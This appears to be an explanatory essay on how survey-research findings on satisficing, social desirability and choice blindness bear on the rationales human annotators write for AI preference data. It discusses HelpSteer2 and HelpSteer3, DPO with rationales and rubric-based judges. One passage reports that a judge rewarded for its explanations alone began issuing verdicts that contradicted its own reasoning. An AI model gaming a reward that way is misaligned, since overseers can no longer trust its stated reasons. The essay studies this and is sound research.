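# Satisficing and Social Desirability in the Human Rationales Used to Train AI

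## Why survey research bears on the reasons people write for AI training

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called annotators, to compare the models' answers, and they train later models on the results. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference pair. Some companies also ask for a rationale, which is a few sentences in the annotator's own words on why that answer is better.

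Survey researchers have long used open-ended questions, which ask people to explain themselves in free text. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, recounts how two divisions of the US Bureau of Intelligence disagreed about these questions in the 1940s. The mediator, Paul Lazarsfeld, judged the answers about as good as those from multiple choice, but not worth the extra cost. Later researchers viewed open-ended questions more favorably. They also developed a fairly detailed account of how people answer questions badly, much of which may apply to annotators.

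### One annotator and an empty box

A user types that they have "a flurk in my glooben", which is nonsense. In one answer, the model apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is more than twice as long, it opens with a line about respectful and ethical conversation, admits it doesn't know the two words, and asks for context. The annotators slightly preferred the longer answer. Below the choice is an empty box for explaining why.

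Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, use this case to show how little a choice alone reveals about the reasons for it. The annotators wrote about tone, saying that the first answer was "a little snarky" and that the request for English "seems dismissive". An outsider who saw only their choice might guess that the longer answer won because it was more complete. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes more generally that preference data records decisions but not the reasons behind them. Two lists of principles can explain the same choices equally well yet give a model quite different instructions.

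The case comes from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the annotators' task. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of seven options, and wrote their justification only after choosing. The options were that either answer was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. The vendor, Scale AI, gave each task to three to five people working independently, a rule that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept.

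Wang and colleagues deliberately left a tie option off the form, to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Yet in 22% of the samples the annotators' preferences averaged out to zero. Annotators could skip a task they felt unable to rate, but those who read both answers, preferred neither and continued had to pick a winner and then explain the choice. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter a non-attitude, and these annotators had to give one and then a reason for it.

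### Where the text goes

The best-known use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. In the common Bradley-Terry method, developers adjust the reward model to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here $r_c$ is the score for the chosen answer, $r_r$ is the score for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss falls to about 0.13. The formula doesn't use the annotators' written reasons. To use them, Wang and colleagues trained a different kind of judge, a language model that writes a justification and then a verdict. It learned to imitate the annotators' sentences, including their stock phrases.

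Developers can also use the text to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers, often to a single prompt. A developer might turn the complaint about snark into the criterion "does not treat the user's wording as a foreign language". If the annotator never minded the snark, every later snarky answer to that prompt still loses points.

The third use is a constitution, a written list of principles for training or judging a model's behavior. Bell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each HelpSteer2 reason as a general principle. They then grouped similar principles, summarized each group and kept the ones that best predicted the annotators' choices. For broader values they used PRISM, a dataset in which people had described in their own words the principles an AI should follow. The PRISM statements are answers to an open-ended survey question, so survey research clearly bears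 on them.

### Four stages, and what people skip

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four stages. The respondent interprets the question (comprehension), recalls relevant beliefs and feelings (retrieval), combines them into a view (judgment), and puts that view into the form the question requires (response). Retrieval produces a skewed sample of those beliefs and feelings because it favors whatever comes to mind most easily, which may not be what matters most to the person.

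For the annotator with the flurk, comprehension means working out whether "why" means giving a personal reaction or applying the client's guidelines. Retrieval means rereading the two answers, which are both on the screen, and recalling what jarred a minute ago. Judgment means deciding whether the snark or the missing detail mattered more. Response means putting that judgment into words.

All this takes effort, so people take shortcuts. Krosnick set out the theory in 1991, borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" to describe settling for an answer that is good enough. In weak satisficing, a person goes through all four stages, but carelessly. Our annotator might recall that the second answer was nicer, look no further, and write "Response 2 is more polite." That is true, but it leaves out the request for English, the one detail a rubric writer could have used.

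In strong satisficing, the person skips retrieval and judgment. They read the question superficially and look to its wording for a cue to an answer they could defend if challenged. The HelpSteer2 form offers plenty of cues, because the annotator has just filled in named scales. They can write "Response 2 is more helpful, correct and coherent" without thinking about flurks.

Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann (2020), in *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality*, expected weak satisficing to make free-text answers shorter and less detailed. They expected strong satisficing to produce answers that miss the question, "don't know", or junk such as a typed smiley. (In their account, strong satisficers also skip comprehending the question, whereas in Krosnick's they comprehend it only superficially.) These signs of satisficing may not be enough for annotators, who could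 also write a fluent sentence made of rating-scale words, which would pass most filters.

According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder, when their ability is lower, and when they are less motivated to answer well. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic and having already formed a view on it. Motivation depends on how much the topic matters to the person, whether they believe their answers will have useful consequences, and how tired they are.

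Much of the support for Krosnick's account comes from multiple-choice questions. When people read a list of options, a weak satisficer should choose the first reasonable one, and in every study of written lists that found an order effect, people chose options more often when they appeared early. The effects were stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills, as the theory predicts. The evidence on motivation is less consistent, since one study found order effects no stronger among people who thought the topic unimportant. Schmidt and colleagues analyzed answers to an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, using 29 web surveys. More educated and more motivated respondents gave better answers on all three measures (length, time taken, and whether a reader could interpret the answer). Respondents gave fewer interpretable answers when the question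 came later in the questionnaire. These are correlations, but they are in the direction Krosnick's account predicts.

### Wanting to look good

An annotator can work hard and still write something misleading. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of Social Desirability Bias in Sensitive Surveys*, describes respondents who underreport what society frowns on and overreport what it admires because they are concerned about how they come across. Psychologists divide this social desirability bias into impression management, where a person knowingly shades an answer for an audience, and self-deception. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* describes self-deception as an inflated view of oneself that the person honestly holds, and adds that some studies have failed to find such a clear split between the two.

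The psychologist Delroy Paulhus tested the division in 1984, in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most when people answered in public instead of anonymously, as one would expect if an audience drives impression management.

If our annotator simply liked the longer answer because it looked like more effort, but writes "it is more respectful to the user" because a reviewer will read it, that is impression management. Tourangeau and Rasinski would place it at the response stage, where people edit an answer they have already formed. An annotator who sincerely believes they judge by respect, and never by length, has nothing to edit, so promising them anonymity should change little.

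Social desirability may explain only part of what is wrong with annotators' rationales. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan's review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and largely situational, depending on the survey's design and on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report. Annotators explaining a choice between two chatbot answers usually have little to be embarrassed about, unless they didn't read the answers properly. Krosnick points out that the textbook example of misreporting, people claiming to have voted when they did not, is partly due to faulty memory. Warning respondents that they might be confusing one election with another cut the false claims significantly.

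### When the question itself is the cause

Question design can change people's answers even when they are trying hard and have nothing to hide. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favored it, compared with 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation. The respondents had apparently taken the inflation questions as a hint about the bill's purpose, which was reasonable. In a follow-up with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made the issue clear.

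Rating scales placed just above the "why?" box could act as the same kind of hint. One HelpSteer2 justification that Bell and colleagues reproduce is organized under the labels "Helpfulness" and "Clarity". The annotator may have borrowed a scale name to save effort, used the client's vocabulary to look competent, or thought of helpfulness because of the scales. Helpfulness may also have been the real reason. It's impossible to tell from the text alone, and the remedies differ. A shorter shift would help if the annotator was saving effort, privacy if they were trying to look competent, and a different screen if the scales had prompted the answer.

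### Labeling as a form of survey response

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) make the fullest case for applying survey research to AI. They observe that a labeling task looks much like a web survey, with a prompt on the screen and a set of answer choices. Both need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. If labelers go through the same mental stages as survey respondents, they should take the same shortcuts and respond to the same incidental details of wording and order. They offer most of this as hypotheses to test.

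Several tests have supported survey researchers' expectation that the design of an annotation task affects the labels. In an experiment by Christoph Kern and others, annotators used one of five screen designs to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Depending on the screen, they marked 52% to 59% of tweets as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech, as Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. Models trained on the different sets of labels differed by two or three percentage points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories, so that the common one does not dominate).

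Survey respondents who learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions start answering "no". Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found a similar effect among annotators checking suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a suggestion when flagging the error meant typing in the right value. If an interface required a reason only for strong preferences, annotators might likewise report many of their preferences as weak to avoid writing one.

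Some survey researchers expect a "don't know" option to encourage satisficing, but this prediction held up less well. When an experiment offered the option to half the labelers, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall labels did not change.

All of these experiments measured labels rather than the quality of written reasons, so applying their findings to rationales is still an inference. It seems a fair one, since writing a reason takes more effort than clicking a button and gives people more opportunity to try to look good.

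### Where the likeness is weak

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter concede that surveys and labeling differ in several ways. A survey asks many different questions and ends when they run out, while a labeler works through nearly identical items and often continues until they choose to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas labelers mostly judge something else, although asking which answer is better does ask for an opinion. Survey answers are used to estimate something about a population, while labels are meant to teach a model a pattern it can apply to new cases.

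Repetition probably both helps and harms annotators' work. The 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues suggests that it makes them more prone to these problems than survey respondents are, and someone on their two-hundredth comparison may have a sentence about a dismissive tone ready to paste. But practice is also part of what Krosnick means by ability, so the same person may notice that tone at once.

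Money is the larger difference. Krosnick's list of motives for answering carefully includes self-expression, altruism and helping governments decide well, but not wages. An annotator works for pay, often below the minimum wage according to the same course, and on many platforms a client can reject the work. That gives the annotator a strong motive to submit something acceptable, which may not be true. A bored survey respondent can leave a box blank, and the researcher at least sees the gap, which the field calls item nonresponse, but an annotator who expects to lose money for a blank box will fill it in.

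Clients run their own checks, such as entry quizzes and hidden test items with known answers. These can catch careless labels, but they are much less useful for checking rationales, because nobody has a correct answer for why a particular person preferred a particular reply.

### Three grades of evidence

Researchers have proposed many remedies and judged them by very different outcomes. The easiest outcome to achieve is that people write longer answers or spend more time on them, but Schmidt and colleagues explain why this is weak evidence that a remedy works. Longer answers tend to be more accurate up to a point, but beyond it the extra words may mean that the person didn't organize their thoughts. People can also answer slowly either because they are being careful or because the question is confusing.

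Better content is a stronger result. To show it, someone has to read the answers and find that more of them can be interpreted, that they cover more distinct themes, or, for annotators, that more of them point to something in the model's reply. "Asks for English, which seems dismissive" would score well on content, though it is only six words long.

The strongest evidence that a remedy works is that a model or set of principles built from the improved text is better than one built from the old text. Kern's experiment provided this kind of evidence for labels. It is expensive to get because it requires training and testing on both versions of the data. Ordinary survey research, however well done, can't provide it because survey responses aren't normally used to build models. Survey studies therefore usually show only that a remedy produces more text or better content, and whether it also improves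 a trained system needs a new test.

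## Deciding whether to collect reasons: what they have added to training

Annotators take longer to write a reason than to pick an answer, and the developer pays for the extra time. The developer hopes the model will learn what people liked about an answer rather than a feature that happened to appear alongside it. In an early public test, Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024, a judging model scored higher when the researchers left the explanations out. Results from 2025 and 2026 are much better, though the researchers kept only part of what annotators had written.

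### What the flurk choice leaves open

The two answers to the flurk message differ in at least four ways. The preferred one is longer, names the two unfamiliar words, opens with a line about ethical conversation, and leaves out the request for English. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained only to score this answer higher, which it could do by giving credit for any one of these differences. Over thousands of pairs, the irrelevant differences should mostly cancel out. But length won't cancel out if longer answers also tend to be more considerate, and it is much easier to detect than a dismissive tone.

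The strength of the preference does narrow down the possible explanations a little. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, "slightly better" meant that neither answer was ahead on correctness or on following instructions, so an outsider could guess that style decided this case. Annotators were also supposed to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal, so a reward model that learned from this pair to favor length would have learned the opposite of the client's rule. In their written reasons, the annotators gave different explanations. They objected to the request for English and credited the longer answer with leaving room for playful engagement. Bell and colleagues draw from these reasons a principle of openness that has nothing to do with detail.

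Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, used stated reasons to separate features that occur together. They turned a reason such as "avoids collisions" into a direction in the reward model's numerical representation, then trained the model to score trajectories (recorded sequences of an agent's actions) mainly by what lies along that direction. When accidental correlations changed between training and testing, the reward model was at best 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. Most reasons people write about chatbots are far less literal than "avoids collisions."

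### Where the text goes in, and what a bad reason does there

One option is to train a judge to write the annotator's justification itself. The loss is the ordinary one for teaching a language model to imitate text:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(j_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, j_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $j_t$ is the next word (or piece of a word) of the justification, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the judge gives it. HelpSteer2 justifications run to about 100 words and the verdict is a single digit, so nearly all of this loss comes from the annotator's prose. The judge learns from a lazy rationale to write "more helpful, correct and coherent" before its verdict, which fits either answer and so doesn't help it choose. It learns from a flattering rationale to mention respect when the choice was really based on length. This is probably worse, because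 anyone reading the explanation to check the judge will find it convincing.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added the text to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their loss for one pair is:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w, y_l)$$

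Here $d_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of its starting version assign to the winning answer $y_w$, and $d_l$ is the same for the losing answer $y_l$. The first term is plain DPO. It raises $d_w$ relative to $d_l$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the frozen copy count. The second term trains the model to produce the rationale $r$ given which answer won, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

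A stock phrase would do limited damage here. The model soon learns to predict it, the second term shrinks toward zero, and what remains is close to plain DPO. With a flattering rationale the two terms teach different things. If annotators chose by length and wrote about respect, the first term makes answers longer while the second makes the model better at talking about respect. Nothing in the formula forces the answers to become more respectful. (Both of these are inferences from the loss, and nobody seems to have trained a model on deliberately flattering reasons to check.)

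When reasons are turned into a rubric, a false one makes later answers lose points, as in the snark example. A vague one becomes a criterion such as "clarity", which does little to distinguish between competent answers because most of them meet it.

### The HelpSteer2 result

Scale AI's annotators typed their justifications into a free-text box with minimal guidance. One of the few instructions was to call the answers "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". Wang and colleagues split each justification into a verdict sentence and an elaboration. Only about half of the verdict sentences contained the word "because", though the elaboration could still supply a reason. In 7.6% of the samples, there was no verdict sentence. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the answers, and some described the answers as equal, which the form didn't allow. The researchers dropped all of these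 samples rather than have a language model rewrite them. That was a sensible way to avoid invented text, but it also removed some of the clearest signs that an annotator had no preference.

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two answers. One version wrote the full justification and then its verdict. Another used the same format but learned only to name the winner. The scaled Bradley-Terry model gave each answer a score and learned from this loss:

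$$-m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 if annotators called the winner slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better, so a strong preference counts for more. The scores below are percentages correct.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
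| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| No further training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

The explanations account for less than half of the 4.6-point gap between 88.1 and 92.7. Leaving them out added 1.9 points, and scoring answers separately instead of choosing between them added 1.5. That gives 91.5, the score of a regular Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't use the strength of the preference. Using that strength added the other 1.2 points.

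Those 1.9 points are also spread unevenly across categories. The biggest loss was in Reasoning, which covers math and code. There, the judge that wrote justifications did slightly worse than the model with no further training. In Chat-Hard, which asks for the better of two good general answers, the same judge beat the verdict-only judge by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues note that Chat-Hard is closest to their annotators' task, and they suspect that explanations of everyday chat answers transfer badly to safety and code. Training on up to three justifications per task instead of one also raised the Chat-Hard score from 71.7 to 82.2.

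They attribute the overall result to a model's ability to infer for itself why one answer is better, which they say is more effective than following the reasons people wrote. They also warn against reading too much into the result, because the dataset had only about 6,600 tasks, all general-domain, and the annotators wrote free-form. More structured guidance might have changed the outcome.

The experiment also doesn't test whether asking annotators for reasons improves their choices. The annotators whose verdicts trained the 90.0 model had all been asked for a justification too. If having to explain a choice makes people choose more carefully, the verdict-only model already had that advantage, so the comparison measures only what the text of the justifications adds to training.

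### Machine-written reasons, good and bad

Just and colleagues got a far more encouraging result in the same year, but they used rationales written by language models. They took 12,000 pairs from each of two existing datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and used mostly a small open model (Mistral-7B-Instruct) to explain the recorded preferences. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers.

On Orca, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. Accuracy on a trivia test was also slightly higher than with plain DPO, by 0.8 points for the Orca model and 1.6 for the UltraFeedback one. Training with rationales also made answers much shorter, with average length on the Orca prompts falling from 2,021 to 364, so part of the win rate may reflect GPT-4o's preference for concise answers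 over rambling ones. That would still be an improvement, but a narrower one than learning why people prefer things.

They then damaged the rationales on purpose, and the results show that training a model on bad rationales alongside preferences can make it much worse. In one test, they shuffled detailed rationales across the dataset, so that each was attached to the wrong pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original rationales, which won 99%. In another test, they reversed the meaning of general rationales. That model won 10% of comparisons, and the model trained on the originals won 87%.

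Few annotators will write reasons that bad, and certainly not for every pair. A satisficing annotator is more likely to write something vague and true. In the closest test, Just and colleagues compared general rationales with detailed ones that pointed to specific parts of the prompt and answer. Both kinds beat plain DPO, and the model improved faster with the general ones. Just and colleagues suggest that themes such as clarity and directness recur across many pairs, so the model can reuse them.

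This result counts against the assumption that rationales a survey researcher would judge better always make better training data. But the vague rationales in this test came from a model that saw both answers and was told which had won. They were consistent and probably relevant, while a tired person's "Response 2 is clearer" may be neither. The test also measured win rate, which can rise without the trained model learning anything about the particular reasons people had.

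The theory in the paper has a related blind spot. Let $Z$ be the preference, $R$ the rationale, and $S$ the prompt with its two answers. Just and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error in training and on new data by:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\left(I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta_1\right)}$$

There are $n$ examples, $s$ measures how widely the loss varies, $I(\theta;Z)$ is how much the trained model depends on the preferences, and $\delta$ limits what else the model absorbs from $S$. The term $\eta_1$ limits how much the rationale contains beyond the preference itself. Without rationales, the model's dependence on irrelevant features of $S$ replaces $\delta + \eta_1$. Rationales therefore help when they contain little irrelevant material, which seems right. But "Response 2 is better" contains nothing beyond the preference, so $\eta_1$ is zero and it counts as an ideal rationale under the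 bound, even though it gives no reason.

### Human reasons as an answer key

Since 2025, several teams have gone back to using human-written text, mostly from Nvidia's larger HelpSteer3 dataset. They now use it to check a judge's own reasoning or to create criteria, instead of training the judge to copy it.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who included much of the team behind HelpSteer2-Preference, took the second approach in *RLBFF*. They started from 40,821 samples in which people had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer separately. A language model extracted criteria from each paragraph, such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to cite the words that supported them. They then kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that answer had mentioned something close to it in meaning, which cut the number of criteria from about 1.2 million to about 100,000.

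A reward model trained to predict whether an answer meets a given criterion scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, two tests of picking the better answer. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 78.5 and 68.9. The comparison slightly favors the first model, because the researchers gave it a criterion chosen to suit each part of the test. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, which cut its lead from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench.

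The JudgeBench score also depended on how strictly the researchers filtered for agreement between annotators. It fell to 72.3 when they loosened the rule, which nearly tripled the data, and to 73.7 when they tightened it, which cut the data to a third. Even after filtering, 55% of the criteria were single words like "clarity". Requiring annotators to agree removes one person's odd opinion, but it also removes a valid point that only one of them noticed, and it keeps stock phrases that everybody uses.

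Two teams at Alibaba used human reasons to grade an AI judge's explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, note that a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. Even when the judge picked the right answer, its explanation failed to match the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team gave a judge extra reward if it was right and its main points resembled the annotator's. After about 70 training steps, both small models trained this way consistently outperformed versions rewarded only for the verdict.

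They also tested whether the human text was necessary. On 49 hand-labeled cases, GPT-5-mini correctly classified a judge's explanation as sound or unsound only 49% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86% when it compared the explanation with the main points of the human one. Although the sample is very small, the gap is large.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model choosing the same answer as an annotator for different reasons. A user wants ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotator took to mean characters. The annotator noted that one answer never names the product, runs over the limit and uses hashtags, while the other omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same winner but praised its emoji and labels. It found none of the annotator's four points, whereas the larger o3 found three.

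To train against this, they had GPT-5 break each human rationale into a checklist of specific points, leaving out generic remarks. The judge then earned:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The outcome part is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. The rationale part depends on how many of the human annotator's points the judge lists and how early. Suppose the annotator made four points and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. Each match adds the fraction of points listed so far that are correct, and the sum is divided by the annotator's four points, so the judge gets (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the two matches had come first, it would get 0.5.

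Changing only the reward raised the average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8 to 82.9 for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 80.3 to 84.6 for a 30-billion-parameter one. A chat model trained with the larger judge scored 69.1 on a creative writing test, against 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge, but the gain on hard prompts was only about two points. These results are good evidence that human reasons can improve a trained system. Rewarding the explanation alone failed because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

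Judges trained on verdicts alone also came to write more like satisficing annotators. The share of their points that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included the human checklist, this share fell to almost zero.

The results have changed since 2024, but several other things changed at the same time. HelpSteer3 is larger and covers code, the base models are newer, and the training method is different. All three teams also concentrated on specific or shared points and ignored the rest. These changes don't solve the problem of flattering reasons, which can also be specific. If an annotator's only point is false, a judge that lists the true reason first and the false one second earns 0.5 under the formula above, but would earn 1 by listing only the false one.

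### A much larger supply

Far more human text is now available. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) released Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

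The answers should also give people more to write about. Language models tend to produce several versions of the same reply, so the researchers prompted a model to write answers that reflect different values. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so it is possible to check whether people who chose the same answer had the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues call the explanations high-quality. They trained the annotators, gave them attention tests, had people audit the explanations, and paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. One annotator liked an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which is specific enough to use in a rubric. Good pay and audits are reasons to expect good text, but an auditor can spot an empty explanation much more easily than a plausible one that isn't the annotator's real reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest using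 the explanations in DPO, as Just and colleagues did. That seems worth trying, but Just and colleagues' results are for machine-written text, and human-written explanations may behave differently.

### When the text is worth paying for

A developer who only wants a Bradley-Terry reward model has little use for rationales, because the loss doesn't use them. The remaining argument for collecting them is that explaining a choice makes annotators more careful. Wang, Liu and colleagues present this as established, citing Nvidia's work, but the HelpSteer2 training comparison can't show it. To test it, someone would have to collect choices both with and without asking annotators for reasons.

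Recent results support collecting reasons when the goal is to produce rubrics or a judge that explains itself, provided the annotators know the subject. HelpSteer2's general-purpose explanations were associated with worse performance on code. HelpSteer3 included code, and the judges that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on its checklists improved on code in both benchmarks.

The developer probably doesn't need a reason for every pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a small set of pairs with human explanations to train a second model to predict how well a judge's explanation would match a human one. They then applied this model to pairs that had only a verdict. As long as they kept updating it during training, the results were comparable to having human explanations for every pair. Collecting careful reasons for a subset therefore seems more worthwhile than collecting hurried ones for every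 pair, especially if a filter as strict as the one in *RLBFF* will discard more than nine-tenths of the criteria.

Machine-written reasons are a cheaper alternative. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests, the best models of late 2025 recovered only about 40% of the points that people had made. Some of that shortfall may be because people don't write down everything they notice. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no human reasons, and scores a judge's explanation on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict. That may be enough to train a good judge, but only the annotators can report that some of them found a request for English dismissive, assuming they know it themselves.

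## Deciding what a reason can prove: whether people know why they chose

An annotator may prefer the longer flurk answer for its length but write that it was more respectful, either to hide the real reason or because they don't know it. Privacy, better pay or a clearer question might lead the annotator to disclose a hidden reason, but annotators can't report a reason they don't know.

### People who didn't know what had influenced them

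In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know their real reasons. In one of their studies, 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

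In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the average share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like their mother used Tide or they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them, but these answers didn't match the real effect. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For at least one, the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

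Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked why they made a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause such a choice instead of looking back at their own thinking. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party works out why people generally enjoy parties, and answers that they liked the guests. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider should be able to produce the same reasons.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Outsiders who hadn't seen the application guessed how each fact would affect the ratings. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

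| Rating | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

People were right about intelligence, where everyone shares the same ideas about what should count, and wrong about the rest. Annotators may be similar. "The code doesn't run" is probably the true reason someone rejected an answer, while reasons about tone or friendliness deserve more suspicion. A developer could run the same comparison by showing outsiders a preference pair and its winner and asking them to write a reason for the choice. If the outsiders' reasons match the annotators', the annotators' text contains nothing that only they could know, though it may still be correct.

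The evidence has some weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants'. The correlations in the table compare group averages across only five facts, so they can hide individuals who reported accurately. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, as with the stockings. Those people would be like the annotator who knows the reason but doesn't give it.

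### Defending a choice they didn't make

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a test that works on individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

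People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterward that something had been wrong, the figure was at most 26%. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had. Others revealed their original reason, such as one who praised the smile of a solemn-looking woman. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

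*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) is a later version that tested moral opinions, which are closer to what a constitution writer would ask about. It had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to support it. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed statements about general principles and 50% of those about current issues, including the few they only mentioned later. Just over half of the participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger views caught more reversals, but they still missed 31% of those where their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

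Before each explanation, the interviewer also restated the reversed view as a question ("so you do agree that..."). Some people may have gone along with it rather than contradict a stranger.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the experiment to AI annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For four of each worker's pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer, labeled as the worker's choice. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. Wu then had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

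| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Points from the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Points from the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that fits either | 71 | 35.5% |

People failed to notice 91% of the swaps, but the table shows that they clearly made up a reason from the wrong text in only 21% of cases. One person had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate". In over a third of cases, people still described the answer they had really picked. In another third, they wrote comments like "Good response. I like it", which look like ordinary satisficing and couldn't reveal a reason even if they had one.

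The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, so many of their preferences were probably weak to begin with. The justification page also showed only one answer. Many professional tools keep both on the screen, which should make a swap much easier to notice.

### How many of them noticed and kept quiet

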